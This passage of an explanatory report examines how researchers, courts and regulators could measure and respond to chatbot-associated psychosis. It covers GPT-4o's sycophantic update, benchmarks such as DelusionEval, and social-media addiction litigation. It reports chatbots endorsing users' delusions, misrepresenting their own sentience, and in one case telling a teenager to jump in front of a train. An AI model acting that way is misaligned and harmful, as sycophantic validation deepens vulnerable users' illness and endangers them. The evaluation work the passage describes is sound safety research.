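Sibling studies of cannabis were possible because national registers recorded drug-related diagnoses. The registers don't record hours spent with chatbots, so researchers would have to contact families. That could reveal a patient's illness to a sibling who didn't know about it, or make the sibling worry about their own risk. The patient would have to agree to the contact first.

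### The arrival and retirement of GPT-4o

When a company changes its chatbot, millions of users get a different product at about the same time for reasons unrelated to their health. GPT-4o is the obvious case to study. OpenAI released it in May 2024, withdrew an excessively sycophantic update in April 2025, and later retired the model.

There are already hints in the timing. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a large online forum about ChatGPT and found that posts about using it for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's release. They estimate that monitoring could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024. However, their statistical model allowed a trend to change only at the dates of twelve major model releases, so it could have placed the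 change at GPT-4o's release even if the trend had turned a few weeks earlier or later for some other reason. The posts also show what people wanted to discuss, not how many were ill, and Dai and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

Harm reports point to a later date. Of the 185 accounts Morrin and colleagues studied, 86 gave the month the harm began, and most of those fell between April and September 2025. The sycophantic update could explain this timing, but OpenAI also introduced memory across conversations that April, and the number of users was growing. The survey opened in August 2025, so people may also have been more likely to report recent harms.

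A stronger study would compare ChatGPT users with users of another chatbot that did not change. Suppose that yearly psychiatric admissions rose from 30 to 40 per 100,000 among ChatGPT users and from 30 to 33 among the others. The estimated effect would be:

(40 − 30) − (33 − 30) = 7 per 100,000

Researchers call this comparison a difference-in-differences. A causal role for chatbots would become much more likely if the gap opened when GPT-4o arrived, widened with the sycophantic update and closed after the model was retired. If chatbots supplied only the content of delusions, a more flattering model might produce more grandiose delusions but no extra admissions.

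The main source of bias is the comparison group, which has to show what would have happened to ChatGPT users if GPT-4o had not been retired. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which used Reddit data, users of AI companions became about 18% less interactive relative to one control group but about 9% more interactive relative to another. People attached to GPT-4o may also have moved to a similar chatbot after it was retired, or become distressed at losing it, and either could hide a benefit of its removal.

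Researchers can study changes that have already happened without exposing users to anything new. But OpenAI holds the usage data and hospitals hold the diagnoses, and linking them would reveal intimate details about people who never volunteered for research. A company that suspects that a model causes illness also can't leave it running to give researchers a clearer result.

### Randomised trials of less sycophantic chatbots

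A randomised trial avoids most of these biases because chance decides who gets which chatbot. Researchers can already vary sycophancy this way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants had no chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one. Those with a chatbot used either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o and talked to it for two and a half to four minutes before making a decision. It would be unethical to give people prone to psychosis a more sycophantic chatbot for months.

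A trial could instead try to protect people who have recovered from a psychotic episode and intend to keep using chatbots. Half would get a version that agrees less, questions unlikely claims and encourages breaks at night. The others would keep the usual settings, and clinicians who did not know who had which version would record relapses. Fewer relapses with the altered chatbot would be strong evidence that some feature of the usual one makes psychosis worse. Each change would need its own trial to show which feature mattered, since encouraging sleep might help on its own.

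If 30% of patients normally relapsed during the trial and the new settings cut this to 20%, about 300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main bias would come from patients who found the new version cold and switched to another chatbot, which would make the two groups more alike. The trial would need to stop early if patients with the usual settings were clearly doing worse.

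Testing whether sycophancy causes first episodes is much harder because they are rare, at 26.6 per 100,000 people a year. A one-year trial would need about 177,000 people in each group to detect even a halving of that rate, and about 23 million in each to detect a more plausible reduction of 5%. Only a chatbot company has that many users, and it would need their consent and access to their medical records to find out who had fallen ill.

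## Measuring chatbot harm without an agreed case definition

Researchers can count cases in a cohort study or trial only if they first decide what a case is. AI-associated psychosis has no case definition, which is an agreed rule for deciding this. Each group that has tried to count cases has used its own rule, and the results differ widely.

### Three counts of different things

The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The Vanderbilt researchers found 28 patients, and the Human Line Project had nearly 300 reports by late 2025.

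| | OpenAI | Vanderbilt | Human Line Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes describe chatbot use that made it worse | People who report harm to themselves or someone close to them |
| Out of | All users active that week | Everyone who received mental health care | Unknown |
| Period | One week | December 2022 to April 2026 | Since the group began in 2025 |
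| Must the chatbot have contributed? | No | Yes, in the researchers' judgement | Yes, in the reporter's opinion |
| Result | 0.07% | 0.013% | Nearly 300 people |

Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project after a relative spent three weeks in hospital. The group's reports are self-selected, so they cannot give a rate of harm. It had data from about 200 members in December 2025, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). By May 2026 it had collected 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"*. The increase could mean more harm or only more publicity.

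Even within one set of reports, the number of cases depends on how a case is defined. The group's website form drew 237 responses, of which Morrin and colleagues could use 185. The count falls to 102 if a case requires clear delusions, and to 50 if the chatbot must also have validated them.

The Vanderbilt rate depends just as much on which patients are counted. It would be 0.026% if it included patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 0.0014% if it included only the three catalyst cases.

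### Why 0.013% does not confirm 0.07%

Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI published two figures, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Only the second is close to 0.013%, and it is a share of messages, not people. If everyone sent ChatGPT twice as many ordinary messages, such as questions about recipes or homework, that share would fall by almost half even if no one's mental health improved.

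OpenAI's figure for users at least counts people, but Vanderbilt's rate should be higher, because psychosis should be much more common among mental health patients than among ChatGPT users in general. Instead, Vanderbilt's rate is less than a fifth of OpenAI's, even though it covers more than three years and OpenAI's covers a week. If both rates measured the same thing, at least one would have to be badly wrong.

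The OpenAI and Vanderbilt figures probably measure different things. OpenAI could count a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and mentions hearing voices to ChatGPT, even if the chatbot has done him no harm. Vanderbilt would count him only if his medical notes described chatbot use that made his psychosis worse. Including people with existing psychosis is also one reason OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week is so far above the roughly 4,100 users who would have a first psychotic episode each week by coincidence.

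False alarms could explain much of the rest. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some of them to detect enough real cases. Suppose that 100 in every million users are really psychotic or manic in a given week, and that the system detects 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag:

80 + 600 = 680 users per million, or about 0.07%

Only 12% of the flagged users would be ill, and the true rate would be 0.01%. A system that missed most real cases could instead underestimate the rate. OpenAI gave no error rates in its announcement and warned that the estimates may change materially as the methods improve. Researchers at Stanford recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions from AI labelling, and want companies to check them by hand and publish their methods.

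### One dataset, two definitions

A case definition also affects who appears to be at risk. A health service might follow 10,000 chatbot users for a year and keep complete records. A loose definition would count anyone whose delusions begin or get worse during a month of regular chatbot use. A strict one would require that a clinician diagnose a psychotic episode, that the person was using a chatbot for at least three hours a day beforehand, and that they had no psychotic symptoms in the three months before that heavy use began.

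| Invented group | People | Loose cases | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 150 (1.5%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Earlier psychosis | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| No earlier psychosis | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 18 (0.2%) |
| Regular use after midnight | 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) | 16 (0.8%) |
| No regular use after midnight | 8,000 | 100 (1.25%) | 4 (0.05%) |

The loose definition gives more than seven times as many cases as the strict one. It also makes earlier psychosis look like the main danger, because people with that history are six times as likely to be cases, whereas under the strict definition they are no more likely than anyone else. Use after midnight doubles the risk under the loose definition and multiplies it by 16 under the strict one.

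Both results come partly from the strict definition itself. Many people with earlier psychosis still have some symptoms, which disqualifies them however much worse a chatbot makes them. People who use a chatbot for three hours a day are also more likely to use it after midnight, so requiring heavy use will make night-time use look dangerous.

The loose definition suits a warning system, which should not miss people whose existing illness is getting worse, and the strict one suits research on whether chatbots cause new illness. Researchers could record each criterion separately and report the number of cases under each definition. They could also grade cases by certainty, as the European criteria for functional tics do with "probable" and "definite" cases.

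### Testing models without patients

AI researchers can avoid defining who counts as a patient by testing the chatbot instead. They supply the user's side of a conversation, collect its replies, and have clinicians or another AI model rate them. The tests differ mainly in where the user's messages come from.

The simplest tests use single messages. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that suggested psychosis and 79 neutral ones, and two clinicians rated the replies. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that, with the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the neutral ones. With GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, the odds were nine times as high.

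For example, if 2% of replies to neutral messages were poor, an odds ratio of 43 would mean that about 47% of replies to psychotic messages were poor. But a test that uses one message cannot show whether a model gives in after a user has insisted for hours.

Psychosis-bench, from September 2025, used longer scripts, which Au Yeung and colleagues wrote in four phases beginning with ordinary use. In turns four to six, the scripted user voiced early delusional ideas and sought the chatbot's approval. The researchers scored whether each model reinforced the delusion, helped with harmful requests and offered a safety intervention. All the models reinforced delusions to some degree, and on average they offered safety interventions in only about 40% of the turns that called for them. These scores describe models from 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

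Unlike a script, a simulated user can also react to what the chatbot writes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes simulated users modelled on 40 sources about real cases. In one case, a chatbot persona told a teenager with schizophrenia to jump in front of a train. Simulated users built this way will resemble people who came to serious harm, since milder cases rarely reach the news or a medical journal.

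Companies also run their own tests, and how much progress they appear to make depends on the measure. OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations rated 92% of its updated GPT-5 model's replies as acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version. That is an 89% drop in unacceptable replies. The company estimated a 65% drop in real use. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

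### DelusionEval, step by step

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replaced invented users with real conversations. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers start with chat logs from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o.
2. They cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and look for ones in which the chatbot showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. After checking by hand, they kept 589 stretches from 18 people.
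3. They give the model under test the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and it writes the next reply.
4. Another model, GPT-5.1, rates from 0 to 10 how clearly the reply shows the behaviour. For endorsing a delusion, 7 or more counts as a yes.
5. The researchers discard the reply, return to the real transcript and repeat the process at the user's next message.

A model's score for a behaviour is the percentage of its replies that show it. These are some of the results:

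| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies. A model could also score well on one behaviour and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed delusions less often than Claude Opus 4.7 but hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

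The measured rate also depends on the definition here. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies but scored 15.6% on the wider category of "delusional" behaviour. This is mainly because the category also includes talk of metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the conversations chosen for that behaviour.

The original chatbots' scores are a poor baseline, because the researchers chose conversations in which those chatbots had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o did much better when tested again. Moore and colleagues add that the test may underestimate the problem in real use, because it leaves out chatbots' hidden instructions and memory of past conversations. The AI judge also introduces error. In earlier work, its yes-or-no labels matched human ratings 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.57).

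When researchers added 350 earlier messages to conversations with GPT-5.4, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But when Luke Nicholls and colleagues tested five models with varying amounts of conversation history, the safer ones, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversation went on, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

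The two studies tested different models, so both results could be right. But Nicholls and colleagues used a single simulated conversation, so their study is the weaker guide to how chatbots behave with real users. DelusionEval is also partly artificial, because the tested model starts from a long run of agreeable replies, mostly from GPT-4o, that it might never have written.

### From a model's score to a rate of illness

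These scores measure chatbot replies, not rates of illness. A score of 37% for endorsing delusions means that 37% of replies did so in conversations that had already gone badly wrong. It does not show that any users become deluded, because no user receives the new replies and the tests therefore cannot measure their effect on anyone's health.

To estimate how many people a model harms, researchers would also need to know how often users have such conversations and how much an endorsing reply changes what happens next. Suppose that 10,000 people a year tell a chatbot about an early delusion. If it doesn't endorse the belief, 5% of them end up in hospital, and if it does, 6% do. One model endorses the belief in 60% of these conversations and a safer one in 10%. The expected numbers of admissions are:

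10,000 × (0.05 + 0.60 × 0.01) = 560

10,000 × (0.05 + 0.10 × 0.01) = 510

The safer model scores six times better, but admissions fall by only 9%. With the same improvement in score, admissions wouldn't fall at all if endorsement had no effect on them, and would fall much further if the effect were larger.

Nobody has measured this effect. The planned study linking chat logs to health records could help, but researchers would also need worrying conversations that ended without harm. Stanford researchers have asked companies to share such borderline cases along with confirmed harms. The same people may also appear in several of the existing datasets, since the Human Line Project supplied the survey responses and, according to Futurism, many of the chat logs.

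### Outcomes that need no new diagnosis

Researchers can also use existing symptom scales to measure harm to people without first deciding whether AI psychosis is a disorder. The Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales, for example, measure how firmly a person holds a delusion, how much time they spend on it, and how much it distresses them and disrupts their life. A clinician could use them to detect that Ruth, the invented patient with the hacked phone, was becoming more certain of her delusion each week, although her diagnosis had not changed. But small changes on a scale may not matter to the patient, and they are no easier to attribute to a chatbot.

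Functional harm, meaning damage to someone's work, relationships or finances, would include people who have been hurt but are not psychotic. Among the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 56.8% described social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. How researchers ask makes a large difference. The rate of reported isolation was 54 percentage points higher among relatives and friends, whose form included a question about it, than among users. Job loss is also hard to interpret because it can come before the illness, as it did for Ruth.

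Hospital admission is easier to verify than delusions. Two clinicians reading the same report agreed much better on whether the person had been admitted (kappa 0.74) than on whether the person had delusions (0.52). Agreement on relationship breakdown (0.57) and financial loss (0.55) was hardly better than on delusions. But admission also depends on bed supply and on whether anyone persuades the person to go, and counting admissions misses everyone who becomes ill and stays at home.

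Researchers need to match each of these outcomes with a record of chatbot use. The technological history that Au Yeung and colleagues recommend could provide one. For research, it would have to record which chatbot and version the patient used, for how many hours a day, when heavy use began, and when someone first noticed symptoms. A relative as well as the patient should say when symptoms began to show, since a patient who believes that the chatbot revealed the truth may not think that anything went wrong.

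## Research funding, law and lawsuits with and without a diagnosis

Researchers can study AI-associated psychosis using their own case definition, but insurers, regulators and courts have different rules. A formal diagnosis could in theory make grants available, give doctors a billing code, help safety agencies count cases and give expert witnesses a recognised condition to testify about. The best test of some of these claims so far is social media "addiction", which neither the DSM nor the ICD lists. American juries still had to decide in 2026 whether companies should pay damages for it.

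### The missing diagnosis in court

Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She said she had used YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9, and that their design had hooked her and damaged her mental health. Hers was a test case for thousands of similar lawsuits.

Before the trial, the companies asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to exclude eleven experts who planned to testify that social media can harm young people. They argued, among other things, that neither manual recognises social media addiction. Kuhl ruled in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) that the lack of recognition alone does not stop an expert from testifying that the condition exists, though the companies could raise it in cross-examination. She let ten of the eleven testify, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company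 Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

The experts did have criteria to work with. Anna Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford, cited the Social Media Disorder Scale, whose nine items follow the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder. Her testimony about a condition the DSM does not list was therefore based partly on a provisional gaming label meant only for research. The scale also shares the weaknesses of the gaming criteria, including items on tolerance and deception that few gaming specialists thought important. The companies complained that under Lembke's own shorthand (control, compulsion, craving and consequences), watching pimple-popping videos could count as an addiction.

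Kuhl's ruling concerned general causation, or whether a product can cause a kind of harm. The DSM's criteria for substance-induced psychosis include a similar test for drugs, but the court's standard was easier to meet. An earlier California decision about diesel exhaust and lymphoma had established that an expert doesn't need a published study that reaches the same conclusion. Otherwise the first people harmed by a new hazard would lose their cases because research takes time.

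The standard still has limits. In another California case, the courts excluded an expert who had concluded from a single trial that a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. The trial's researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive.

At Kaley's trial, Victoria Burke, who had treated her at 13, testified that the DSM did not list social media addiction, according to Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist’s testimony* (2026). Burke first diagnosed Kaley with generalised anxiety disorder, then changed the diagnosis to social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She called social media a "contributing factor" but had never assessed how long Kaley spent on it each day.

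Google's lawyers could cite the company's own records, which put Kaley's average viewing of YouTube's short videos at 1 minute 14 seconds a day. A psychiatrist hired by the two companies being sued said that Kaley used the apps to cope and would probably have had the same problems without them, according to Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026). Critics of gaming disorder had made a similar argument about players with depression. Lembke defined addiction for the jury but had not been asked for an opinion on Kaley, according to Daily Journal's *Google tells jurors plaintiff not addicted to YouTube in bellwether trial*.

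The jury had to decide whether the design or operation of the platforms was a "substantial factor" in causing or worsening Kaley's problems, not whether social media addiction is a disease. A psychiatrist would want to know whether the apps caused, triggered or aggravated her illness, but in this court any of the three could meet that test if the contribution was more than trivial.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies liable and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Kuhl's court refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

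Kaley won without a recognised diagnosis of addiction, but she had recognised diagnoses for the harm. Most people who sue over chatbot-related psychosis would be in a similar position. A doctor may have diagnosed mania or a psychotic disorder, and the dispute would be about what caused it.

Other judges may be stricter. Law360's *Courts Must Stick To The Science On Digital Addiction Claims* says courts have differed on whether a condition's absence from the DSM is enough to exclude testimony about it. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) criticizes some federal judges for leaving doubts about an expert's reliability to the jury instead of settling them first. Both articles come from law firms that defend companies, but their concern that jurors are poorly placed to judge disputed science is reasonable.

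### When a diagnosis makes a claim harder

A recognised diagnosis can also work against the people suing. In a federal case, families argued that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy could cause autism or ADHD. Their experts had analysed these two conditions together with other disorders of brain development. The judge found that this obscured the question of cause, because the families were claiming for two distinct diagnoses. She excluded the experts' testimony for this and many other reasons.

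Meta and Google made the same argument against an expert who had grouped many kinds of mental harm. Kuhl rejected it, partly because the young people in the social media cases had not tied their claims to two disorders.

A formal diagnosis of AI psychosis could have a similar drawback. Suppose an expert has good evidence that long chatbot sessions worsen mania, sleep and delusions, but only some of the people studied would meet the criteria for the new diagnosis. A plaintiff suing over worsened mental health could use all of that evidence, but one suing over "AI psychosis" might have to show that it holds for that diagnosis in particular.

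### Claims and laws that did not depend on a patient

Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. The Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) had sent her case to a jury because there was evidence that features of Instagram drew her into compulsive viewing. Her lawyers had to explain how the product worked and what it did to her, but they didn't need a new category of illness to do so.

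Some claims did not involve a patient. A school district in Kentucky received about $27 million in settlements over the costs of a mental health crisis among its students, according to the Miami Herald's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*. New Mexico sued Meta under consumer protection law, and a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled users about the safety of its platforms.

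The largest sum also came from a case brought by governments. Ortutay and Chan report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states. That is more than 2,800 times what Kaley's jury awarded. Settlements don't establish that anyone was addicted, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* that a second Los Angeles trial never took place because a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta after the other companies had settled.

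Legislators have also acted without a diagnosis. Australia barred under-16s from having accounts on the main social media platforms, with fines of up to $50 million for companies that fail to comply. American states passed laws on phones in schools and on checking users' ages, and an industry group is challenging some of these laws in court, according to RTÉ. These rules depend on age or place, which a school or company can check, whereas a platform has no way of knowing which of its users have a disorder.

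The Australian ban shows that blunt rules do not need a diagnosis to justify them. It applies equally to a 15-year-old who can't stop scrolling and one who checks messages twice a day. Kuntz (2026) reports in *Engineered Addiction* that experts consider the evidence behind the ban inconclusive.

### Who pays for research on chatbot harms

The US National Institute of Mental Health, the largest public funder of mental health research, does not require applicants to study a recognised disorder, so the lack of a diagnosis need not prevent it from funding research on chatbots. In 2013 its director, Thomas Insel, announced that it would move away from DSM categories towards features that cut across them, such as fear, attention and reward. Reviewers may still prefer familiar disorders, but a study of delusions and chatbots could already fit under psychosis.

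Clinical research so far has also proceeded without a new label. The chat-log study planned by UCSF and Stanford covers people with mental illness in general. Pierre and colleagues had no funding for their report on Ms. A, but case reports cost little to write. Funding matters much more for the cohort studies and trials that could test whether chatbots cause illness.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced grants of up to $2 million in total for outside research on AI and mental health. Its call for proposals listed topics such as how people express distress and delusions in different languages, and did not require applicants to study a particular diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues credit wider public discussion of AI-associated psychosis with encouraging industry to fund such research. If they are right, the popular name helped attract funding before psychiatry had officially named the condition.

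The grants create a conflict of interest, because OpenAI chooses which research on its own kind of product to support. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a company has more reason to pay for studies of how to detect distress than for a study of whether its most popular model put people in hospital. Companies could reduce the problem by giving the money to an independent body that chose the projects, and by sharing usage data, which researchers can't replace with grant money.

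Charities have fewer commercial interests in the answer. In 2026 the British mental health charity Mind began a year-long commission on how AI affects vulnerable people and society. The commission covers much more than psychosis, so it can also look at eating disorders and dependence on chatbots.

A diagnosis could plausibly bring in more research money, but this is untested. Research on internet gaming disorder grew after 2013, but nobody has counted the grants or shown that the label caused the growth. A label could also direct money to the wrong question. If a funder set up a programme on "AI psychosis", researchers would have a reason to recruit people with clear delusions and leave out those whose mania, insomnia or self-harm had got worse.

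### Insurance codes

American insurers normally require a diagnostic code before they pay for treatment. Most people in hospital with chatbot-related psychosis can already get a code. Ms. A's unspecified psychosis and the Danish student's manic episode both have one, and the treatment would be much the same under a new name.

The gap is wider for people who are harmed but not psychotic. Marc Potenza, an addiction psychiatrist at Yale, told Kuntz that doctors could perhaps record problematic social media use under the ICD-11 category "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors". Someone with a damaging attachment to a chatbot might fit there too. But insurance claims in the United States still use codes from the previous ICD, so this would not solve the billing problem there. A catch-all category would also mix chatbot users with people who shop or exercise compulsively, which would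 make the chatbot users hard to count.

Au Yeung and colleagues think that recognition might help convince insurers that the problem is legitimate. Nobody appears to have checked whether insurers have refused to pay for care because AI psychosis has no diagnostic code.

### Official action on chatbots

Governments have begun to act on chatbots and mental health without relying on a diagnosis of AI psychosis:

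| Measure | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Letter from US attorneys general, December 2025 | Consumer protection |
| New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025 | A symptom (suicidal thoughts or self-harm) and disclosure that the chatbot is not human |
| California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026 | The same symptom, disclosure, and extra protections for minors |
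| Illinois's ban on AI therapy, August 2025 | Professional licensing |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI, December 2025 | Signs of distress or dependence, and time spent |
| US medical-device law | What the maker intends the product to do |

The attorneys general wrote through their national association to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the makers of companion apps such as Replika. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional GenAI presents a danger to the public" and demanded stronger safeguards. Because "delusional" here describes the software's output rather than an illness in the user, the officials did not have to show that any particular person had become psychotic. The letter is not a law, but companies can see from it which outputs might lead to enforcement.

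New York and California require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This requirement is easy to justify because suicidal thoughts are dangerous whatever the diagnosis, but it misses many people with delusions. Ruth, the invented patient who believes her employer has hacked her phone, might never mention suicide, and neither law requires a procedure for when a chatbot keeps agreeing with her about the hacking.

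China's draft rules were broader. They would have required companies to step in when a user showed extreme emotion or signs of dependence, have a person take over when a user talked about suicide, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The two-hour rule is simple to enforce, but it treats two hours of language practice the same as two hours of messages about a secret mission. It resembles China's limits on gaming, which also began without a formal diagnosis.

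Under US law, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. A chatbot that a company sells as a treatment for depression would normally qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot usually would not, even if millions of people use it as a therapist.

In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a public advisory meeting on AI devices for mental health. Most general-purpose chatbots fell outside its main subject. Adding AI psychosis to the DSM would not change this, because the legal test concerns the condition a product is meant to treat, not one it might cause.

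### Lawsuits over delusions

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis who began using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Within three weeks he was convinced he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he became anxious, paranoid and unable to sleep. The man, Allan Brooks of Ontario, sued OpenAI in California in November 2025. His suit was one of seven filed together, which combined claims about defective design, negligence and consumer protection. None of these claims requires AI psychosis to be a recognised disorder.

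In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI after her son killed her and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his paranoid beliefs, including beliefs about her. The case does not depend on Adams having used a chatbot. Her son's state of mind matters to it, but the harm to her can be shown without a psychiatric diagnosis.

Proving that a chatbot caused the harm will be the harder problem for people who sue. The experts in the social media trial could cite many studies and reviews, whereas an expert on chatbots and psychosis has case reports, hospital notes, a few surveys and analyses of chat logs from people who had already reported harm. California's more lenient standard might let such an expert testify, but a federal judge could well decide that the evidence is too weak to allow the testimony.

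Even a real effect might be too small to win a case on statistics alone. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. If an exposure multiplies a risk by RR, the share of exposed people's cases that would not have happened without it is roughly:

(RR − 1) / RR

If heavy chatbot use raised the risk of a first psychotic episode by 50%, RR would be 1.5 and the share would be one third. Chatbots would then have caused many episodes, but any one heavy user who had an episode would probably have had it anyway. The share passes one half only when the risk more than doubles. In 1995 a federal appeals court used this reasoning to reject claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects.

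Many courts don't strictly require a doubling of risk, and evidence about the individual can make up for a smaller increase. Chat logs such as the Danish student's could be especially useful. The formula also applies to extra cases of illness, so it is little help in judging whether a chatbot made an existing psychosis worse, which may be easier to prove.

Chatbot companies may find it harder than social media companies to blame other people's content. A teenager on Instagram sees posts that other users wrote, but ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. That could make it easier to prove that any harm came from the product's design, although it doesn't show that the replies made anyone ill.

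### The costs of an early label and of none

People can respond to a label even when it has no official standing. Kuntz describes research in which social media users overestimated how addicted they were, and those who felt more addicted also felt less able to control their use. The researchers suspect that frequent talk of addiction contributes to this. The reverse is also possible, since people who struggle to control their use have good reason to think they are addicted. Still, the findings are a reason to be careful about telling worried chatbot users that they may have a new form of psychosis.

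The lack of a recognised diagnosis may also have drawbacks. Burke never measured Kaley's daily social media use, and the Danish student's doctors did not follow up his mention of ChatGPT. A diagnosis might have prompted more questions, though clinicians can ask them without one.

The evidence that information is being missed is therefore stronger than the evidence that only a diagnosis can fix the problem. Similarly, Kaley's case shows that the lack of a diagnosis gives the defence an argument in court but does not always defeat the claim.

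### Reporting harms like side effects

Au Yeung and colleagues propose that Britain adapt its Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects, to cover mental health harms from AI. Britain set up the scheme in 1964 after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors and patients can report a problem without proving that the medicine caused it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, already accepts reports about medical software and AI.

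Under the proposal, clinicians would ask about chatbot use and report suspected harm through a standard form. Users and families could also report problems to the companies. Researchers and developers would look for patterns and change the models, and regulators would check that they had made the changes. Au Yeung and colleagues want regulators to make parts of this compulsory, including outside audits and notification of serious incidents. Olisaeloka and colleagues also call for adverse-event reporting, as part of monitoring that lasts as long as a chatbot is in use.

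Since a report would not need a diagnosis, a doctor could simply write "new delusions during heavy use of ChatGPT". Drug regulators then look for problems that people report unusually often for one product. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 200 of 10,000 reports about other chatbots:

(60 / 1,000) / (200 / 10,000) = 3

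Regulators often investigate further when the ratio is 2 or more and there are enough reports to make chance an unlikely explanation. The method does not require knowing how many people use each chatbot, which helps because companies rarely publish detailed figures.

But publicity can produce the same result. If 40 of those 60 reports came in only because of a television documentary about that chatbot, the ratio without them would be (20 / 960) / (200 / 10,000), or about 1.04, which is not a signal. Under-reporting is an equally serious problem. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a typical drug-reporting system missed about 94% of side effects. Doctors who never ask about chatbots would miss an even larger share of the harm.

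Reports about chatbots are also harder to interpret than reports about medicines. A tablet has a fixed dose and a batch number, whereas a company can change its model overnight, and two people using the same version may have completely different conversations. A useful report would need the date, the model, the settings and ideally the chat log. The log may contain intimate information about the patient, as well as details about relatives. Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge this privacy risk when they suggest secure logs that investigators could consult after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

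The MHRA would also need wider powers or help from another regulator, because most general chatbots are not medical devices. A voluntary scheme could start sooner, but companies could ignore it. Even a compulsory scheme could only identify a suspicious pattern, such as a rise in reports of delusions after a model update. Researchers would then have to compare that model's users with similar people who used another model.
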